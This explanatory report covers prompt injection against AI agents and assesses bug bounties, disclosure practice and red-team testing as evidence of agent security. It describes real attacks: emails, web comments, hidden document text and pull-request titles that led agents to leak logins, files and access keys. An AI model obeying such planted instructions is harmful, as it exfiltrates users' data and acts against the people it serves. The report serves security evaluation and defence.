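# Bug bounties, vulnerability disclosure and automated attack testing as evidence that AI agents are secure

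## Prompt injection and what counts as assurance

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside content and take actions for a user, such as opening web pages, searching a mailbox, running code or sending a message. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and runs the actions that the model requests. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator, the business that set the agent up. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists it among the weaknesses that agents inherit from the language models they are built on.

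Companies that develop AI agents offer several kinds of evidence that their agents can withstand prompt injection. They pay outsiders to report flaws, hold contests, publish scores, and train AI systems to attack their own products. Judging this evidence requires some knowledge of how prompt injection works and what a security claim must contain.

### One agent and one inbox

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's Atlas web browser, gives a hypothetical example. A user asks the agent to summarise the key points of their unread email, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.

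The harness first combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request into a single text for the model. The model responds with a call to list the unread messages, and the harness runs the call and adds the result to the same text. When the model opens each message, the harness adds its body too. One of the messages is from the attacker, who knew the email address but has no password or access to the user's computer. The harness has now placed his words a few lines below the user's.

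The model produces its next step from this text, usually another line of the summary. If the attack works, the model instead searches for tax documents and then calls the mail tool with the attacker's address. Unless another check stops them, the harness carries out both calls with the user's permissions, since they have the same form as calls the user wanted. The user may still get a summary and notice nothing. OpenAI has shown a working attack of this kind, in which an email written by its automated attacker led the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

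A language model can follow instructions planted in an email because it takes in everything as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. No reliable mechanism enforces a boundary between the system's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved email, as the security researcher Ariel Fogel explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by how trusted their source is. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says a model has to rank instructions from safety policies, developers' product guidance, users' requests and information found online, and treats prompt injection as one of the problems that arise when the ranking fails. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and attackers write text to defeat it, for instance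 by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Developers can't simply train the model to disregard every instruction in an email, because people want an agent that can act on a colleague's request to move a meeting.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The attacker in the inbox case uses indirect prompt injection, which means placing hostile text in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, email, file or tool result. He never enters the conversation himself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. When a user opened the assistant beside a web page, it could follow instructions on that page that the user could not see.

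In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types instructions into the conversation to override those of higher priority. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who used a short request to get Bing Chat to disclose its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and has usually only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

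Jailbreaks also come from the person at the keyboard, but their target is the model's refusals. The user wants content or help that the developer has trained the model to withhold, and may try to get it by inventing a scene in which the model has no restrictions. Usage is loose at the edges. Greshake and colleagues counted the evasion of content restrictions as prompt injection, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reserves the term for malicious instructions hidden in tool results. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model at release.)

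Reported failure rates differ a good deal between direct and indirect prompt injection. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and an average of 3.77% of indirect ones. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between these rates means little. Still, a reader who sees either figure labelled only "prompt injection" could badly misjudge how safe the inbox is.

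### Why no patch closes the whole class

An ordinary software bug is in specific lines of code, and once a programmer corrects them, the input that triggered the bug no longer does. This is true even of SQL injection, the older attack people tend to reason from when they first hear of prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them.

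In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the piece in December 2025. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives instructions and data through one channel and processes both by predicting the next token. Detectors, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may well never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

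The agent's behaviour is also probabilistic. The same email may fail against an agent nine times and succeed on the tenth, so a single failure gives some evidence about the attack's success rate but doesn't show that the agent is immune. Small differences between such rates can be pure chance. In one of Anthropic's tests, switching on an extra protection appeared to raise the share of successful attacks from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference was one attempt out of 2,800, which Anthropic rightly called noise.

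A developer can block the phrasing of a known attack, or train the model to ignore it, but an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. David C warns in particular against filters that look for known bad phrases. OpenAI took a similar view in a December 2025 post that compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering. The post called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and said that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". Developers have some interest in lowering expectations, but this admission also counts against a product that OpenAI was then promoting, and it agrees with what the NCSC's specialist concluded from how the models work.

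Defences can still help, and none of this proves that every future design will be vulnerable. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, holds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. The pessimistic argument is also about what the model can guarantee, and ordinary code around the model can rule out particular outcomes. For example, an inbox agent with no means of sending anything out cannot forward tax documents, however persuasive the email.

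David C advises designers to put fixed limits on what the system can do. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can trick into using its privileges for him. One rule he cites would reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so that an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger may do. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a milder version, in which fixed rules restrict the addresses that its Gemini agent can open or pass information to. Google's stated reason is that no detector catches every injection attempt. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the NCSC has since urged sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls for agents.

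Such limits make an agent less useful, for example by preventing it from replying to email. They can also fail in ways their designers did not foresee. Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it already contained the commands the attacker needed.

### How testers look for flaws and count them

Suppose an outside researcher finds an email that successfully attacks the inbox agent. The developer may run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its rules. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The flaw may then receive a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The catalogue is better suited to a flaw in a particular product that an update can remove than to a model's general tendency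 to follow instructions in untrusted text.

Developers also arrange red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. A static test replays a fixed set of known attacks. It is inexpensive and repeatable, but Anthropic warns in its system card that a model may do well against established patterns and remain vulnerable to new ones. An adaptive attacker revises its attacks after seeing how the target responds.

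Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) covers a study in which researchers hardened small models with a new training method. Ready-made attacks then succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts, on average, in a public set of agent tasks. But attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke into as many as 10% of a smaller group of tasks. Some of the difference arose because the researchers had picked that group for its known weakness.

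Protections outside the model are called safeguards. Anthropic uses probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Other safeguards prompt the user to confirm an action first. A score may be for the model alone or for the model with some or all of these safeguards on.

Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. They can count it per attempt or per scenario, where a scenario is one test situation, such as the inbox task. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each, without safeguards and with the model reasoning at length before it acted. In that test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

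### What assurance requires

Assurance is evidence and argument that justify a stated degree of confidence in a stated security claim. The claim must specify the whole system, including the model, the harness, the safeguards and the surface, which is the setting where the agent works and an attacker can reach it. Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between surfaces, as VentureBeat's figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since replaced, show. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. A general claim that Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection would therefore have been dangerously misleading for the graphical interface, though fair for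 the coding environment.

A security claim has to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and how many tries it gets. Anthropic describes the threat model of its adaptive tests of Opus 5 as deliberately permissive, because the attacker works directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. It argues that real attackers seldom know the details of their target and that they risk detection with each attempt. This is reasonable, but the details of a test can also make it understate what an attacker could do. In the coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with a program that had developed its attacks against earlier models. A program that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

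Evidence then needs an argument to connect it to the claim, which public discussion tends to leave out. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, though the article gave the number of scenarios and limited the result to Anthropic's own software. The test's strengths are that Anthropic kept the scenarios out of training, made sure the agent always saw the attack and used a program to check whether it succeeded. To conclude that the agent is safe on the open web, someone would have to argue that the 129 scenarios Anthropic chose resemble what the web contains, and that attackers with more than ten tries and new ideas would do no better.

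Anthropic published browser results for the bare model and for the strongest configuration. At least one attack succeeded against the bare model in 11 scenarios with extended reasoning and in 15 without it. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs the probes, but not always the classifier that blocks actions. The published browser results include no figure for a customer who uses the probes alone.

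### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Much of what developers publish about agent security supports one of three claims: that they look for flaws, that they fix the flaws they find, or that few flaws remain. These claims need different evidence, although they sound like steps towards the same conclusion.

A company can support the claim that it looks for flaws by describing how it looks. Google reports that its security teams planted hidden injections in documents, emails and web pages before it launched Gemini's agent features, and that it works with outside researchers through a vulnerability reward programme. This is good practice, but customers can't learn from this description how often the attacks worked.

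A developer's claim that it fixes the flaws it finds needs a record of what testers found, what the developer changed and whether the attack still worked afterwards. OpenAI's account of Atlas gives part of such a record, reporting that OpenAI retrained the model and strengthened safeguards in response to a new class of attacks, then shipped the changes to users. A "fix" for prompt injection can mean very different things. The developer may have blocked one email, the trick behind it, or the forwarding of documents by any route.

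A long list of repairs cannot establish that few flaws remain, because that is a claim about attacks nobody has found yet. The study that Help Net Security covered gives a reason to be wary of such lists. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods that neither had been exposed to. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attacks succeeded against it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

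Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had chosen hard ones, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. They think this is at least partly because an attack tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so thousands of successful attacks may use only a handful of techniques. If they are right, a developer that reports training an agent against thousands of attacks has given little information about its remaining vulnerabilities. The developer would also need to report how many distinct techniques those attacks used and how the retrained agent performed against attackers whose methods were not used in training.

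## Standing bug bounties: what they pay for and what they exclude

A standing bug bounty accepts reports all year from anyone who follows its rules, whereas a contest or live hacking event has a closing date. Google has run one for ordinary software since 2010. Bounties for AI products are more recent. OpenAI opened its first in April 2023, and Google (2023) and Microsoft both set out terms for AI products that October.

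Many companies that build AI products still have no bug bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 such companies and found that 40% ran a bounty, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build the models themselves, about half mentioned AI flaws and 8% had no public reporting channel.

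### The path of a report

A researcher who has written an email that makes an inbox agent forward the user's tax documents first has to find out where to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts for *FLARE-AI*, and found that many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounties for others, has seven fields, while one run by the security organisation MITRE has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher reached it and from what location, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. This gap is serious for agents because attack success rates vary so much between surfaces.

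In triage, the developer's staff decide whether the report is in scope, whether someone else has already reported the flaw, and who should deal with it. An agent flaw may lie in the model, the harness, a safeguard or a connected app, and these can belong to different companies. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, for example, sends researchers to OpenAI if the flaw is in an OpenAI model.

Duplicate reports cause more trouble. The policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 on HackerOne, another bounty host, pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. That is sensible for ordinary code, where one faulty function can cause problems in a dozen places, but all prompt injections arguably share one underlying cause, the missing boundary between instructions and data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic applies the rule that strictly, though the wording gives its staff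 a lot of discretion. Anthropic also warns that it will probably close as duplicates any reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, if a general fix already under way would cover them. Microsoft may not pay for patterns against which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Both rules save money and time, but they also mean that a bounty's count of paid reports can leave out weaknesses that the developer knows about and has not yet fixed.

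Staff then try to reproduce the attack. A prompt injection that worked for the researcher may fail for staff by chance, or because the developer has since updated the model. Microsoft pays only for flaws still present in the latest version. Five companies in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI reports.

If the attack works, the staff rate its severity. Andrew Paverd said on a Microsoft podcast (2024) that a bounty first needs a clear definition of a bug, and that the company had to extend its severity scale to cover AI. Severity is hard to rate for an agent because it depends on which tools each user has connected.

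Bounties usually pay more for more severe flaws. Microsoft also pays more for better reports, so a critical code-injection flaw earns $30,000 with an excellent report and $10,000 with a poor one.

The developer next has to fix the flaw, but prompt injection seldom has a complete fix. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered AI reports before Google gave them their own programme. The rules acknowledged a similar difficulty by distinguishing loopholes that need a fix from "abuse risks", which often come with a useful feature and call for protections around it.

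After handling a report, the developer can publish an advisory, request a CVE, let the researcher publish, or disclose nothing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, all three companies paid for reports of agent flaws but issued no advisories or CVEs, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026, alongside its existing bounty for security vulnerabilities. The new programme accepts reports of AI-specific risks that may not count as conventional vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two programmes.

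OpenAI's bounty mainly covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of an agent doing something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of other potentially harmful actions if the researcher can show "plausible and material harm". It excludes jailbreaks, although it sometimes runs private bounties for particular kinds, such as those that yield dangerous biological information.

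The inbox attack fits this description well, since it has an outside attacker, a victim and a harmful action. OpenAI names the attack explicitly, so researchers don't have to argue over whether prompt injection is a security flaw.

The programme's general conditions are harder to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that a qualifying issue must be fixable through clear steps, and that OpenAI will not reward requests for "general product improvements". For example, a researcher might find that the agent trusts any message that appears to come from the user's employer. If only retraining the model would fix this, OpenAI could reasonably class the report as either a bug or a request for a product improvement.

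SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top award of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with recommended mitigations. heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security* reports a range of $250 to $5,500. Both maximums are far below the $100,000 that heise online reports for OpenAI's security bounty.

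### An attack that works one time in twenty

OpenAI's 50% threshold measures how reliable an attack is, regardless of how many agents it can reach. If an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and it hijacks 5% of the agents that read it, the attack falls far below the threshold, even though it would hijack about 500 agents if 10,000 read the page. An attack that works 60% of the time would qualify even if it reached only ten agents and hijacked about six.

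Persistence also helps an attacker who has only one target. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give about a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. Fourteen emails cost almost nothing to send, although each failure gives the developer or the user another chance to notice the attack.

The case for the threshold is that staff have to see an attack succeed before they can confirm it, work out which part of the system failed, and check whether a fix has helped. If an attack works half the time, five runs give a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. If it works 5% of the time, staff need 59 runs for a 95% chance. Checking a fix for such an attack is just as laborious, because an unrepaired agent would often resist the attack 20 or 30 times in a row by luck. A small team with a long queue of unsolicited reports has good reason to insist on attacks it can confirm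 quickly.

This argument is weaker when a developer can automate the runs. Anthropic made thousands of attempts in its coding test of Opus 5, so a large developer should easily be able to run one attack 59 times. Researchers can also do most of the work themselves. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, proposes that they submit the attack, the exact model and settings, a success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a log of one full success. Staff would then check the claimed rate. Twenty attempts is on the low side for attacks that rarely succeed, since an attack with a 5% success rate has about a one in three chance of failing all 20 times.

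OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts behind its 50% threshold, a number that matters for attacks with success rates close to 50%. Over ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 45% will reach five successes about half the time. Researchers can still report less reliable attacks, and OpenAI may act on them or reward them case by case, but the published rule gives little reason to spend weeks looking for them.

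### How the other programmes compare

The terms below are from the programmes that come closest to covering agents. Microsoft's and Anthropic's terms come from their own rules. The figures for Google's top payments come from SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, which reported them when the programme began in October 2025.

| Programme | Agent flaws that can earn a reward | Main exclusions | Top payment |
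|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacking by third-party text at least half the time; other agent actions with plausible and material harm | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses without demonstrable impact | $7,500 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Rogue actions; theft of sensitive data; help with phishing | Jailbreaks; content violations | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
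| Microsoft Copilot Bounty Program | Flaws with a demonstrable security impact on customers | Injection that affects only the attacker; leaked system prompts; content issues | $30,000, or $8,000 for "inference manipulation" |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including ways around Claude Code's permission prompt | Jailbreaks; harmful content; hallucinations | No maximum in the written policy |

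Google bases its payments on the outcome of the attack and the importance of the product. An attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. Paying by outcome suits prompt injection because Google can price the damage without first identifying the line of code that caused it.

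Microsoft has a wider range of categories, and the category can affect the award more than the attack does. "Inference manipulation", the category that best fits a prompt injection, pays at most $8,000, while a critical code-injection flaw can earn $30,000. Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies, so researchers have an incentive to carry an injection through to a conventional security failure. They can expect much less if they only show that the model followed the injected instructions.

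The Copilot programme covers the consumer assistant, which researchers test with a personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in Outlook, Teams and Word, is the product closest to an inbox agent in an office. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could claim the rewards. However, Microsoft says it reviews every submission for eligibility and may pay for some under other programmes.

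Anthropic's policy is the hardest to apply to prompt injection, which it does not mention by name. It excludes issues with "model content and responses", and an agent that obeys a hostile email has in one sense produced a bad response. But it includes failures of the permission prompt, which the same email might cause. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* would not help a researcher who found such an attack, because it is for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to break its content rules whatever the question. An earlier round offered up to $25,000 for one.

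All four developers exclude jailbreaks from the programmes in the table. Google's reasons, quoted by Piao and colleagues, are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. In their sample, three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, while ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted it. Treating the two differently is reasonable for a programme that aims to protect users from outsiders. But Google's point about infeasibility also applies to prompt injection, so whether an attack harms someone other than the attacker probably explains more of the difference.

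### Silence and legal protection

A bounty adds more to the public evidence when researchers can describe what they found. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* states the company's position as "we buy bugs, not silence". To be paid, researchers must give Google reasonable notice before publishing, but Google says it does not try to control what they disclose or how.

Anthropic's policy is stricter. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Microsoft applies its own coordinated disclosure policy. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules followed Bugcrowd's standard disclosure terms.

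Researchers also need some protection from legal action, because probing another company's systems can breach its terms of service or computer misuse laws, even when the researcher means well. A safe harbour clause is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not.

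Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it decides what counts as good faith. Researchers must stay out of other people's accounts, keep no data they come across, and never threaten to publish in order to get paid. Microsoft has a separate legal safe harbour for its bounties. In the 2024 version of its security rules, OpenAI extended legal protection to research on model behaviour, even though it paid nothing for most reports from that research.

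These promises bind only the company that makes them, but a realistic test of an agent may also involve a mail provider, a website and a connected app whose owners have made no such promise. OpenAI accepts reports about agents connected to other companies' services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, but requires researchers to obey those companies' terms. It also requires them to use their own test accounts as victims. These limits protect real people, but they encourage researchers to test small, simple set-ups rather than the crowded mailboxes and shared workspaces that an attacker would target.

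### What the published numbers include

Google publishes the largest totals. According to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, it paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. That sum covers everything from Android to cloud services. Infosecurity Magazine reported that researchers had earned over $430,000 for AI-related findings alone between the start of the older abuse programme and October 2025.

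Most of that AI money may have come from a single event. In April 2025, Google invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products, received more than 70 reports and paid out over $400,000. It is unclear from the published figures whether the $430,000 includes those payments. If it does, all other AI reports over several years earned very little by comparison. Invited experts with a few days, a clear target and Google's engineers nearby may find more than the public does through an open form. They may also have found flaws that anyone could have reported earlier.

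OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Soon afterwards, heise online found 416 cases on the Bugcrowd page and an average reward of around $590. The Safety Bug Bounty, then newly public, had rewarded two cases. These totals do not separate prompt injection from ordinary web flaws, so they provide little evidence about the security of agents.

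HackerOne's 2025 figures for the bounties it hosts, as reported by tianpan.co, showed a 540% rise in prompt-injection findings and a 270% rise in programmes with AI in scope. If both figures cover the same programmes and period, findings per programme rose by only about 70%, and most of the growth came from more companies adding AI to their programmes' scope.

None of these figures shows how many prompt-injection reports a developer received, what share were valid, how many it rejected as unreliable or out of scope, or how long a fix took. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to finish the investigation promptly, but it sets no target time for a fix. The share of rejected reports would be especially useful under a 50% rule, because a developer could reject 40 working attacks as too unreliable and learn a lot about its agent from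 them without any of them appearing in the public record.

### Machine-written reports

AI tools have made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that does not exist. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. It had warned of the problem in March (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). The pause does not cover its AI programme, and Google has encouraged researchers to look for flaws under its other bounties.

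Other programmes have had similar trouble. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, announced the end of their HackerOne bounty in January 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Intel has suspended its bounty too, but has not confirmed that AI-written reports were the reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

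Some of the extra reports describe real flaws. TechRadar also reports that Microsoft's monthly security updates fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, and attributes the growth largely to AI tools. Staff may therefore face more of both real and invented flaws, with no quick way to tell them apart.

Anthropic requires a working proof of concept with every submission and closes false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI. For prompt injection, the argument for a strict reproducibility rule is stronger than it was a few years ago, because software can now generate hundreds of claimed attacks with supposed success rates of 5%, and each could take 59 runs to check. Requiring a complete log of the attempts would screen out some of these claims, but logs are also easy to fabricate.

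### Why a low count is hard to read

An accepted report is solid evidence that a flaw existed, but the absence of accepted reports is much weaker evidence that flaws are rare, because the number of accepted reports also depends on how likely someone is to find and report each flaw and what share of those reports the rules accept.

Two agents can have the same bounty total even if one has far more flaws. Suppose one agent has 100 exploitable flaws, outsiders report four of them, and two of those reports meet the rules. Another agent has only four flaws, but researchers work on it so intensively that they report two, and both reports qualify. Each developer pays two bounties.

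Low pay reduces the chance that anyone looks for agent flaws. A researcher who can earn up to $100,000 for a conventional vulnerability at OpenAI has little financial reason to spend a month on an agent flaw worth at most $7,500, though many people do such work for recognition or out of curiosity. Narrow scope has a similar effect, since experienced researchers read the exclusions before they choose a target. Some findings never reach a developer. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media, which they attribute partly to difficulty finding the right reporting channel.

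A low count of reported vulnerabilities would be stronger evidence of security if the developer also showed that people had tried hard to find them. It could publish how many researchers tested the agent, roughly how many hours they spent, which version they attacked and what they could have earned. If a large reward went unclaimed for a year under broad rules, and dozens of skilled people were known to have pursued it, that would be respectable evidence that the agent is hard to hijack. Open bounties rarely produce such a record, because researchers who find nothing have no reason to file a report.

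## Flaws found and reported by outside researchers

Bounty totals do not show how an attack worked or what the developer did about it. Researchers often publish those details themselves. Each account establishes that a particular failure happened in a particular product, and usually explains how, but a collection of accounts does not give a failure rate.

### Emails and web comments that hijacked assistants

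EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely matches the inbox attack. The attacker only had to send one email and needed no account at the victim's company. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how the email evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and then got around a filter that removes links. Copilot could then leak the private data it was working with, without the victim clicking on anything. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, which sends out stolen data as part of a web address.

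The research team Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft issued a CVE with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, although it had made the repair on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

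Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, passed the text of web pages to its model without separating it from the user's request. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, showed that an attacker could exploit this with a Reddit comment, without controlling the site. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

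Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that was building a competing agent. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. The attack appeared to fail in another test on 13 August, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped attacks of this kind. Brave's timeline lists no CVE or payment.

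On 1 October 2025, Brave reported a second Comet flaw, in which the agent followed instructions hidden in screenshots. Brave published its account, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), on 21 October. Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear from the post whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw.

### A permitted address in Claude Cowork

Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine, an isolated environment that blocks most outgoing traffic. This is the kind of fixed limit that the NCSC's David C recommends, but Anthropic left its own API on the list of permitted addresses. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows how an attacker could exploit that exception.

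PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack on Cowork using a document that the user had found online and uploaded. The attacker controlled the document, which contained instructions in tiny white text and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the largest file it could find, a loan estimate with personal and financial details, to that account. It never asked the user for approval. The demonstration used the small model Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5, which is known to resist injections better, to send out customer records by the same route.

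The researcher Johann Rehberger reported the underlying weakness before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025. PromptArmor published its own demonstration in January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch, and says Anthropic acknowledged the weakness but did not fix it. The report mentions no CVE or payment.

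Anthropic had called Cowork a research preview with "unique risks" and advised users to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise a prompt injection. After publication, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

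### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Many projects there have an AI agent that responds automatically when someone opens an issue (a post about a problem) or a pull request (a proposed change). On a public project, strangers can open either one, and the agent may hold access keys that let it change the project.

The security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, developed an attack they named "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. In one demonstration, Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's agent posted its own access key as a comment.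 OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub's default settings can withhold keys from pull requests that come from copies of a project. The danger to a project therefore depended partly on how its owners had set up the agent.

Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed amount, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster republished, Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command the attack relied on and added security advice to the documentation. When Guan went public on 15 April 2026, none of the three developers had issued a CVE or an advisory.

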